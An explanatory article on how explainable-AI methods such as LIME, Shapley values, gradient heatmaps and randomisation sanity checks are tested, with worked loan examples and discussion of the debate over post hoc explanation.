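# Testing AI explanation methods: benchmarks, user studies and suppliers' own checks

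## Explanation methods and what it means to test one

An explanation method is a procedure that produces an account of why an AI model gave a particular output. The field that develops these methods is called explainable AI, or XAI. It exists because people cannot understand most modern models by inspecting them directly. Anyone can follow the branches of a short decision tree, but a neural network may contain millions of interacting numbers, and printing them out would not help a doctor understand why the model flagged a patient. Researchers have therefore developed post hoc explanations, which are produced after the fact for models that were not built to be readable.

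Such an account is much shorter than the computation it describes, so it leaves things out. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats any explanation as a second, simpler model that approximates the first. A poor approximation can still look good, and readers who wanted an explanation because the model was opaque will have trouble noticing the errors. Testing a method means checking whether its explanations are accurate and whether they help anyone, using evidence other than how plausible they seem.

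### The kinds of explanation and who reads them

Feature attribution gives each part of the input (a word, a patch of an image, an entry on a form) a number for its contribution to the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a widely used method. LIME divides the input into pieces that a person can recognise, makes thousands of copies with random pieces switched off, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting copies close to the original more heavily. The weights in that sum, usually cut down to a handful, are the explanation. Shapley values, which are worked through in the next part, divide the output among the features by a rule from game theory. Gradient heatmaps colour each pixel or word by how fast the output changes as that pixel or word changes slightly. Computing this requires access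 to the model's internals.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a lender telling an applicant that it refused a loan because their income was £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000. Ideally the explanation gives the smallest change that works, but they note that offering several different changes may help more, since the applicant may be unable to make the smallest one.

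Concept explanations use categories that people already use, rather than pixels and words. For example, one might state how strongly the classification "zebra" depended on stripes. A self-explanation is a language model's written explanation of its own answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes free-text rationales from chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps that a model writes out before its answer. Some researchers instead describe a model's internal activity. They may use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the activity with a few active features from a large set, or look for circuits, groups of components that carry out some step together. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, point out that attribution can be applied to such internal units instead of input features, by switching some off, running the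 rest of the model and observing how the output changes.

The people who use explanations also differ in what they need. Developers look for faults. Professional users have to decide whether to act on an output. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a doctor sees that sneezing and headache counted towards a prediction of flu and the absence of fatigue counted against it, and can compare this with medical knowledge of flu. For people affected by a decision, Wachter and colleagues propose three aims: to understand it, to contest it, and to learn what to change to get a better result next time. Auditors and lawyers care more about whether the decision was lawful, for instance whether the model discriminated. Users also differ in how much time they have. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) observe in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that a clinician at the bedside must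 grasp an explanation quickly, while a scientist may have hours to study one. An explanation that suits one group may be no use to another, and a test result from one group does not necessarily apply to others.

### One loan decision, two attributions

Suppose a lender's model gives each applicant a refusal score based on three yes-or-no features. The score rises by 60 points if the applicant has high debt (D), a missed payment (M) or both, and by another 20 if they have short job tenure (T). An applicant with all three features scores 80 and asks why.

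Anyone computing a feature's contribution must first decide what the model receives when that feature is absent. The value or distribution that replaces the feature is called the baseline, and here it is "no". According to *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023), a large family of methods, including LIME and Shapley values, differ mainly in their choice of baseline and in how they summarise the effect of removing features.

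The simplest summary comes from removing one feature at a time and measuring how far the score falls. Setting D to "no" leaves the score at 80, because the missed payment still adds the 60 points. Setting M to "no" also leaves it at 80, because the debt still adds them. Removing T lowers the score to 60. The attribution is therefore 0 for D, 0 for M and 20 for T.

Shapley values come from a 1953 result by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley on how to divide a payout among players who earned it together. Start with a form on which every answer is "no", switch on the applicant's three features in some order, and note what each one adds on arrival. D adds 60 if it arrives before M and nothing if it arrives after. Each happens in half of the six possible orders, so D averages 30. M also averages 30, and T adds 20 whenever it arrives. In symbols, let *F* be the set of all features, *S* a group of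 features already switched on, and *v*(*S*) the score with only that group on. The Shapley value of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the group *S* comes before *i*. For D there are four such groups. D adds 60 when nothing comes before it (weight 1/3) and 60 when only T does (weight 1/6). It adds nothing when M comes before it, with or without T. The weighted sum is 20 + 10 = 30.

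| Calculation | D | M | T | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature at a time | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Shapley values | 30 | 30 | 20 | 80 |

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, would have called the first row a mistake. Their example was the logical expression "1 OR 1". The result is still 1 if either value is hidden, so checking one value at a time makes both look irrelevant, which they considered plainly incorrect. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) makes the same objection about two interchangeable parts of a model's internal representation, which each get zero although the prediction needs one of them. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among attributions that take the form of a simple sum, only Shapley values meet three conditions together: the contributions and the starting score add up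 to the output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature never loses credit when a change to the model maintains or increases its effect. The one-at-a-time figures fail the first condition because they account for 20 of the 80 points.

However, the proof matters only to those who want these conditions. Zheng and Raskutti argue that contribution and redundancy are separate questions, and that a feature can contribute a good deal yet be redundant once the others are known. Their method uses the smallest of a feature's possible contributions instead of the average, and for the loan it gives D 0, M 0 and T 20. If the applicant paid off the debt, the score would stay at 80. The zero for D gives this result, while subtracting D's Shapley value would wrongly give 50. But if the applicant had neither the debt nor the missed payment, the score would be 20. The Shapley values then give the right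 figure (80 − 30 − 30), while the two zeros would wrongly give 80.

Both calculations are correct. Removing one feature at a time shows how each removal would change the score with the other features left in place, while Shapley values divide the whole score among the features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that asking which of two attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, because each method rests on its own mathematical choices. For example, LIME fitted to all eight combinations of the three features would give D and M equal weights somewhere between 0 and 30, depending on how steeply it discounts combinations far from the applicant's own.

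The baseline is another such choice. Suppose each feature is present in half of all applicants, independently of the others, and an absent feature takes its average effect across applicants instead of "no". The starting score is now 55, and the Shapley values shrink to D 7.5, M 7.5 and T 10, which cover the remaining 25 points. Sarpong and Commey describe another convention, which averages only over cases that share the features already known. The two kinds of average generally agree only when the features are independent, and debt and missed payments presumably are not. An attribution is therefore hard to interpret, and harder to test, unless its baseline is stated.

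### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Usefulness is how much it helps a person do a task, such as predicting what the model will do or making a correct decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found that researchers often conflated faithfulness and plausibility. Sun lists usefulness alongside them and calls it utility.

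Jacovi and Goldberg invented a case that shows how usefulness, plausibility and faithfulness differ. A model classifies texts, and a heatmap marks the words it supposedly relied on. The heatmap marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users find the marked content words convincing and the marked punctuation odd, so they accept more of the right outputs and fewer of the wrong ones. The heatmap is useful because it improves their decisions, but it is plausible only when the model is right. It is never faithful, because the marks have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg admit that the case is extreme, but whenever explanations tend to look better for right outputs than for wrong ones, users' decisions will improve somewhat, and that improvement is not evidence of faithfulness.

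The loan example shows the opposite combination. "D 30, M 30, T 20" divides the score accurately and looks sensible, but an applicant who takes it as advice and pays off the debt gains nothing. The same numbers may be useful to a data analyst who wants to know which features drove the score, so usefulness depends on the reader and the task.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue against testing faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation is right because, they say, people who already understood the model would not need the explanation, so their judgement measures plausibility. An experiment by Lundberg and Lee seems to be an exception, since its participants knew the rule being explained. They told 52 people a story about three men who were paid according to the best score any of them achieved. The men scored 5, 4 and 0, the payment was $5, and the participants divided the credit. Their answers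 agreed much better with Shapley values ($3, $2 and $0) than with the other methods compared. But the participants were judging how to share credit fairly, and the one-at-a-time figures ($1, $0 and $0) describe the same rule just as accurately. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Shapley values are plausible, in the sense that they match intuition.

Confusing the two qualities can cause harm. If a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend, a judge given a convincing but false explanation of the prediction may be worse off than one given no explanation. No explanation simpler than its model can be completely faithful, so Jacovi and Goldberg recommend measuring faithfulness by degree, for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

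### Three levels of test

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted tests by who takes part and how closely the task resembles real use. Their scheme is still the common reference point.

The first level, called functionally grounded, involves no human participants and uses a formula as a proxy for an explanation's quality. The formula may count how many features the explanation uses, or measure how much the model's output changes when software deletes the highest-ranked features (comprehensiveness) or keeps only those (sufficiency). Such a score is cheap and repeatable, and it suits methods that are not ready to test with users. However, someone has to establish separately that the score relates to anything people care about.

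Human-grounded tests ask people to do simplified tasks. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, say what would have to change for the model to give a different output, or predict the output from the input and the explanation. The prediction task measures simulatability, which is how well someone given the explanations can predict the model's output on new inputs. Lay participants are easier to recruit than doctors or loan officers, and the experimenter can control how hard the task is.

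In an early experiment at this level, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Twenty-seven graduate students with training in machine learning looked at ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with LIME's. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The effect is large, but all the students saw the same pictures twice, so some may have noticed more simply because they were looking again. The experimenters had also planted a single, visible fault. The result supports the claim that LIME can help people trained in machine learning spot a fault of that kind, but it does not establish that LIME helps a radiologist.

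A claim like that needs an application-grounded test, in which real users do real tasks, such as doctors making diagnoses or loan officers deciding applications. Success is direct evidence, because the test measures what the system is for. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding comparison with how much an explanation written by another person would have helped. These experiments are slow and expensive, and the experts involved have little time to spare. It therefore matters a lot whether cheaper tests can predict their results, and in 2017 Doshi-Velez and Kim listed as an open problem which formulas suit which applications.

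Researchers have heavily favoured the tests that take the least effort. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes, Pathak and colleagues, 2023) reviewed more than 300 papers that introduced an explanation method. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that look right, and one in five tested the method with users. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) reviewed eleven surveys from 2021 to 2025 and found that testing still favoured formulas that don't involve people.

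Researchers also disagree about what to measure. At a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, Timo Speith of the University of Bayreuth presented a review of attempts to classify the tests. The review found nearly 250 proposed properties for judging explainable AI across 160 publications, according to the seminar's report, *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly. Speith called the findings preliminary, and the number overstates the variety because many of the terms overlap or are synonyms. Faithfulness, for example, is also called fidelity, correctness and descriptive accuracy. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) sorted the contributions of 362 publications into 41 groups of similar metrics, which are easier to work with but still don't amount to a consensus.

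Part of the confusion comes from treating a property and a metric as the same thing. Gipiškis and Kurasova use "property" for the quality someone cares about, such as faithfulness, and "metric" for the calculation meant to measure it. Different metrics for one property may rank the same methods differently, and papers sometimes use one name for different calculations. User studies have a similar problem with the word "understanding". Speith urged researchers to state whether they are measuring a person's understanding of the explanation, the output or the model. Stumpf and colleagues distinguish the understanding people report in a questionnaire from the understanding they show when tested.

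## Ways explanations mislead

An explanation method can calculate correctly and still leave the reader with a false belief about the model. In the loan example, two correct calculations gave the applicant's debt 0 points and 30 points, and someone who sees only one may assume it fully describes the debt's effect. Other failures come from the choice of baseline, the shape of the model, suppliers who want to hide something, and readers themselves.

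### Methods disagree about the same prediction

Data scientists regularly get conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and Shapley values in their daily work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 often got conflicting results. Nearly all of them ignored differences in the raw numbers, because the methods use different scales. They were bothered when the methods chose different top features, ranked them in a different order, or disagreed on whether a feature counted towards the output or against it. One had seen a case where bankruptcy contributed to a loan denial according to one method and counted against the denial according to another.

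Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. Four apply to the *k* highest-ranked features, and the other two compare whole orderings of any features the user selects. One method might list income (+), debt (+) and age (−), in that order, while another lists debt (+), income (+) and age (+).

| Measure | What it computes | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top *k* features that both lists contain | 1 |
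| Rank agreement | Share that both lists put in the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both lists give the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's coefficient, from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order) | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order | 2/3 |

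Depending on the measure, these two explanations agree completely or not at all.

Krishna and colleagues then applied six methods to models trained on four datasets. They used LIME, KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values) and four methods based on gradients: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input), gradient times input, and Integrated Gradients (which adds up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input). On COMPAS, a dataset that describes criminal defendants by seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for several defendants. On news sentences, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, the rank correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP was 0.90 for large image segments, but the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad,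 compared pixel by pixel, was only 0.001.

Scores like these are hard to compare across datasets. With seven features, any two lists of five share at least three, so feature agreement on COMPAS cannot fall below 0.6, and random lists would average about 0.71. Disagreement also doesn't mean that one of the methods is wrong. Suppose a model adds 3 points per unit of feature A and 1 point per unit of feature B, and an applicant has an average A and a very high B. The gradient ranks A first because the score is most sensitive to it. But measured against the average applicant, A contributed nothing, so B ranks first. This difference probably explains a pattern in the COMPAS results. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which measure sensitivity, agreed with each other, as did gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, which measure contribution, but the two groups disagreed strongly.

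Practitioners seldom have a way to tell whether two explanations really conflict or just answer different questions. In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7.0%. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method itself, such as its theory or publication date, rather than the explanation shown. Of the 14 participants who had met such disagreements at work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

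Developers can also train models so that explanation methods disagree less about them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a way to do this that lets the developer control the degree of agreement. However, agreement is weak evidence that explanations are faithful. On the loan, Zheng and Raskutti's method gave the same figures as removing one feature at a time, and those figures could still mislead an applicant.

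### The baseline changes the answer

As the loan example showed, a feature's Shapley value depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey set out three conventions for choosing one. Let *f* be the model, *x* the applicant's form, *S* the group of features switched on and $\bar S$ the remaining features. The value *v*(*S*) in the Shapley formula can then be any of these:

$$v_{\text{fixed}}(S)=f(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S})\qquad v_{\text{marginal}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\,[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})]\qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\,[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$$

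Here *x*′ is a single reference form, such as one with every answer "no", and *X* is a randomly chosen applicant. The marginal baseline uses all applicants, and the conditional baseline uses only those who share the features in *S*.

Suppose the lender replaces its model with one that ignores missed payments (M) and adds 60 points for high debt (D) and 20 for short job tenure (T). Half of all applicants have each of the three features. Short tenure is independent of the other two, but 90% of applicants with a missed payment also have high debt. An applicant with all three features scores 80.

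| Baseline | Starting score | D | M | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed (every answer "no") | 0 | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| Marginal | 40 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Conditional | 40 | 18 | 12 | 10 |

With the conditional baseline, the missed payment is assigned 12 points even though the model doesn't use it. Before anything is known about the applicant, the expected contribution of debt is 30 points. A missed payment makes debt more likely and raises that expectation to 54, a gain of 24. If the debt is already known, the missed payment adds 0. Its score is the average of the two, which is 12.

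An auditor who wants to know whether the model reads missed payments needs the 0. The 12 is a reasonable measure of how much the payment record reveals about the score. A drawback of the marginal baseline is that it runs the model on combinations of features that seldom or never occur together. Correlated features have also misled people in real cases. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe a poor explanation that suggested a criminal-justice model depended on race, when it more likely depended on age, which was correlated with race in the data.

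The choice of baseline also affects how well an attribution predicts the model's behaviour. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) tested Integrated Gradients with two baselines, one setting every feature to zero (the average value, for tables) and the other setting every feature to its minimum. The zero baseline was generally worse at showing how the output responds when a feature changes, and both were often close to chance. Bilodeau and colleagues stress that a user cannot tell in advance which baseline suits the task without detailed knowledge of the data and the model.

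### Explanations change while the output stays the same

Gradients measure slope, and a function can stay at nearly the same height while its slope swings wildly. Take a model whose output is *x* plus a tiny, rapid ripple:

$$f(x)=x+0.01\sin(1000x)$$

At *x* = 0 the slope is 11. If *x* increases by about 0.003, the output rises by only 0.003, but the slope becomes −9. Judged by the gradient, the feature strongly raises the output at the first point and strongly lowers it at the second.

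In 2019, research groups led by Ghorbani and Dombrowski exploited this kind of fragility to manipulate explanations of neural networks. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) describes the attack on images, in which noise too faint for a person to see changes the explanation in whatever way the attacker wants but leaves the classifier's output unchanged. Smoother models offer some protection. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) proved that gradients carry information about a model's other predictions if its slopes and curvature are known to be low.

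However, some sudden changes are correct. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof by Fokkema and others that smoothly varying attributions can fail people close to a decision boundary, because the right advice may switch direction there. A test that rewards only stability would therefore penalise some accurate explanations.

Rankings of features by their importance across many predictions can also change when a model is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) surveyed 77 public datasets and found that on 68% of them, the rankings were unstable when the same kind of model was trained again from a different random seed. The cause is correlation between features. If two features carry nearly the same information, one trained model may rely more on the first and the next more on the second, with little difference in accuracy.

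Caraker and colleagues proved that no ranking in this situation can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. If two equally good models rely on features A and B in opposite orders, a faithful and complete ranking must put A first for one model and B first for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. The proof-checking program Lean has verified the argument. Caraker and colleagues also studied gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another. Under their assumptions, whichever of two correlated features the first tree happens to pick gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the other, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.9, that is about five times as much.

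Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that Shapley values may describe each of these models correctly. The mistake is to treat a ranking from one training run as a fact about lending or medicine. They propose averaging the Shapley values of at least 25 models and reporting ties between features that can't be separated, which cuts reversals in the ranking to below 1%. But the average describes a group of models, and a lender that uses only one of them still owes the applicant an explanation of that model.

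### A model can hide a feature from its explanations

LIME and marginal Shapley values depend on the model's outputs for artificial inputs, many of which no real applicant would submit. If a model treats those inputs differently from real ones, the explanation will reflect behaviour that affects nobody. In 2020 Slack and colleagues used this weakness to fool both methods. According to Gipiškis and colleagues, such manipulation produces explanations that replace race or gender with acceptable features, even though the model discriminates.

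Suppliers may be able to produce misleading explanations without tampering with the method. Günther and colleagues cite research in which developers built a model and its explanations together so that the explanations always looked harmless, as well as evidence that auditors have difficulty checking local explanations after the fact. A supplier that controls both the model and the choice of method has many ways to present a favourable account, and more when methods disagree. An explanation that doesn't mention race is therefore poor evidence that the model ignores race. Comparing the model's decisions across groups of real applicants at least provides evidence that does not depend on the explanation.

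### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau and colleagues showed that no algorithm in one large class of methods can remove these faults for one common use, working out how the output would respond if a feature changed. An applicant deciding whether to raise their income needs to know this, and so does a developer who suspects that a model relies on a watermark in an X-ray.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Attributions are complete if they add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. They are linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Both Integrated Gradients and SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's Shapley-value method, meet these conditions, so Caraker and colleagues misread the theorem when they cite it as proof that completeness and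 linearity cannot coexist.

Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the feature can vary around the case in question and that the baseline includes values further away. They also assume that the model comes from a class that can combine any local behaviour of interest with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Unlike linear models, ordinary neural networks satisfy this second assumption.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with a single feature, such as income, and a score for the chance of approval. Completeness then requires income's attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. If the applicant scores 70 and the average is 50, income gets +20. Two models can both give this applicant 70 and average 50, even if one model's score rises with income near the applicant's income and the other's falls, as long as their scores at distant incomes make the averages match. Income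 gets +20 in both models, so the applicant cannot tell from the attribution whether earning more would help. Linearity extends the construction to models with many features.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of hypothesis tests. Suppose someone uses an attribution to decide which of two behaviours a model has. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly ruling it out when the model has the first. Taking the worst case over all models in the class, the theorem gives

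$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1,$$

and a coin toss also achieves a total of 1.

Real training might never produce the worst-case models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance. For a family of simple curves with a random coefficient, they proved that the attribution had the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 examples per dataset, they varied individual features and checked whether the attributions predicted how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed near chance in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to chance on images.

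Bilodeau and colleagues discuss a study of cancer trials in which researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. That inference is not valid in general, because a feature with a Shapley value of zero can still change the model's output.

The theorem does not apply to linear models, and it does not show that Shapley values divide credit wrongly. People can still learn how a model responds by running it repeatedly with changed inputs. In one of Bilodeau and colleagues' examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether ten pixels influence a model, with no false alarms and over 90% of real influences detected, provided that the output cannot change too steeply. It is not yet known whether a method that needs much less computation can offer comparable guarantees.

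Günther and colleagues extended the question beyond attributions. They start with all the models that a user considers possible, keep those that give the observed output, and then keep only those that also give the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if this last step rules out some pattern of outputs on other inputs. SHAP and anchors (if-then rules meant to hold around a case) fail this test for decision trees of unlimited depth. Gradients and counterfactual explanations fail it for differentiable functions in general. All four become informative once the user knows that the model is simple in a suitable sense, for example that a tree is shallow. The proofs concern tabular data, and they suggest a modest improvement, which is that a supplier could state how smooth or complex its model is alongside each explanation.

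### Readers favour explanations that match their beliefs

Readers often check an explanation against their own expectations, so they may not notice when it is misleading. In Krishna and colleagues' online study, 32% of the reasons for preferring one explanation were that it matched the participant's intuition. One participant, for instance, argued that prior offences and length of stay were important features. Using intuition this way is risky because, if a model did rely on race, the accurate explanation might look odd and the false one sensible, and the reader would dismiss the evidence of discrimination. Another participant, however, saw an explanation dominated by age and race as a possible sign of biased data.

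The study suggests confirmation bias but doesn't measure it, because the participants reported their own reasons and had no correct answer to compare them with. Gipiškis and colleagues argue that an explanation which fits a user's initial beliefs can give a false sense of reliability. Afroogh and colleagues make a similar case about medical images. A heatmap highlights a region but doesn't show why the model responded to it, so a radiologist may assume that the model has found diseased tissue there when it is responding to an imaging artefact that the radiologist can't see.

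Empty explanations can also reassure people. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites an experiment in which explanations with no real content produced self-reported trust similar to that produced by genuine ones. Some heatmap methods trace the edges of objects whatever the model has learned, so their heatmaps look right for reasons unrelated to the model.

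### The dispute over abandoning post hoc explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for models that are readable by design. Hatherley and colleagues quote her central argument that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, making the original unnecessary. If it is simpler than the model, the user may not know which parts of the explanation are wrong. Afroogh and colleagues recount one of her examples, in which a method gave almost the same explanation for labelling a picture of a dog "husky" as for labelling it "flute".

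Users can see how a readable model computes an output, but the model can still be unstable under retraining. Lasso, for example, fits short linear formulas that anyone can read, but it tends to keep one of two correlated features and drop the other. Caraker and colleagues' ratio between the two features is infinite in that case. A readable formula may therefore include income this month and the debt-to-income ratio instead after the next training run.

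In February 2026, Afroogh and colleagues, a group of nearly 50 researchers from universities and companies, went further and called for a move away from the explainable AI (XAI) paradigm. They object to using post hoc explanations to build users' trust in complex models. They list 13 problems, including what they call the proxy model paradox. If an explanation matches the model completely, the model was never opaque and needed no explanation. If it matches only partly, explaining the relation between the two requires a further model, and so on without end.

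The second half of this argument is weak. If an explanation only partly matches the model, we need to measure how large the errors are and where they occur, but that measurement need not be another explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree for the same reason. The evidence for the other problems on the list, such as unfaithful explanations and unwarranted trust, comes from experiments and does not depend on the paradox.

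Afroogh and colleagues want domain experts to verify and certify a system's outputs, instead of giving users explanations. They compare this with acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors have prescribed for decades based on clinical tests, without fully understanding how it works. They reject the compromise of having experts approve post hoc explanations, because approval does not make an unfaithful explanation faithful. However, they would keep LIME, SHAP and similar tools for developers debugging a model, under a more modest name than "explanation".

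Hatherley and colleagues defend a wider role for post hoc explanations. They note that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and that human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement. A post hoc explanation may likewise help a doctor predict how a system will respond to different inputs or notice when it is wrong. Because they defend these explanations as useful rather than faithful, their case depends on experiments with particular users and tasks. They accept that such explanations cannot fully solve the problem of opaque models and recommend combining them with other evidence, such as a system's reliability and the data behind it.

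*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) offers a narrower defence by treating an explanation as a statistic, a summary of a function too complicated to take in whole. An average income is a sound statistic even though it does not show how income is distributed. By the same reasoning, a developer who proposes an explanation method should state which question its numbers can be used to answer.

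Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient is sound in this sense for sufficiently small changes to a feature. They proved that it distinguishes without error between models that respond to such changes and models that barely respond, whereas SHAP and Integrated Gradients offer no such guarantee. However, few people outside a development team want to know about tiny changes. An applicant wants to know whether an extra £5,000 of income would change the decision, and the lender can answer a question that specific by running the model again with the higher figure.

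Both camps can accept these direct checks, and both see a use for explanation tools in development. They disagree about what to give patients and applicants, who cannot run the model. Expert certification may show that a lender's system is reliable overall, but it doesn't give a rejected applicant a reason for the decision that they could dispute. Post hoc explanations may not be enough for disputing a decision either, according to a 2026 analysis by Freiesleben and others that Günther and colleagues cite.

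## Tests that alter the model or the input

Researchers can test an explanation without recruiting users or knowing the right answer in advance. In a randomisation test, they scramble the model and check whether the explanation changes. In a removal test, they leave the model unchanged, delete the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest, and check whether the output changes. Both tests produce automatic scores of explanation quality.

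### Scrambling the weights or the labels

A neural network's weights, the numbers that connect one layer to the next, hold what it learned in training. If replacing the weights with random numbers leaves an explanation unchanged, the explanation cannot have described what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and applied them to heatmaps for image classifiers.

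The first test draws a heatmap for a trained network, replaces the weights of the top layer (the one nearest the output) with random numbers, and draws the heatmap again. It then does the same to each layer below until no trained weights remain. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large network trained on the ImageNet photo collection. A variant randomizes a single layer and leaves the others intact.

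For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a handwritten 3 might carry the label 7, and trained a new network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. A network can do this only by memorising, and on new images it does no better than guessing. Its heatmaps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. They give the example of randomly reassigning the diagnoses in a set of CT scans. If the explanation stays the same, it does not depend on the relation between a scan and its diagnosis.

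Both tests measure how similar two heatmaps are, and a method passes if the similarity is low. Adebayo and colleagues ranked the pixels and computed Spearman's correlation, once with the signs of the attributions and once without. They also used two measures from image processing. One of these, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches of two pictures.

| Method | How it produces the heatmap | Result |
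|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Takes the slope of the output for each pixel | Pass |
| GradCAM | Adds up the last convolutional layer's coarse maps, weighted by their average gradients | Pass |
| Guided Backprop | Computes the gradient but discards negative values at each layer on the way back | Fail |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies GradCAM by Guided Backprop | Fail |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Combine gradients with the pixel values | Mixed |

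Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM produced nearly the same heatmaps however much of the network was random. Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had become random, and the correlation with the original heatmap stayed high if the signs of the values were ignored. When the signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. An analyst who looked only at the picture could have mistaken the heatmap of a largely random network for a real explanation.

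The outline survives because these methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, so the photograph shows through whatever the gradient is. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying an image by random numbers, which left its structure visible. The effect is strongest for images whose background pixels are zero, such as handwritten digits.

They also found that an ordinary edge detector, which uses no model, produces images strikingly like some heatmaps. To see why, suppose a very small network slides one random 3×3 filter across an image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nearby results were positive. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge, so edges appear in the heatmap even though the network has learned nothing.

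### Why passing is weak evidence

The review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* describes sensitivity to the model's weights as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. For example, a method that draws a new random heatmap every time would pass a test of this sensitivity because its output always changes, even though the heatmaps explain nothing about the model.

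Noise can even get the best score. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, trace this to the formula for SSIM, which contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}.$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of two heatmaps within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and *C* is a constant. Two unrelated random heatmaps have a covariance of zero, which makes the factor very small. An informative heatmap that keeps some resemblance to its earlier version gets a worse score. Gradients in deep networks behave much like noise, which may partly explain their good results.

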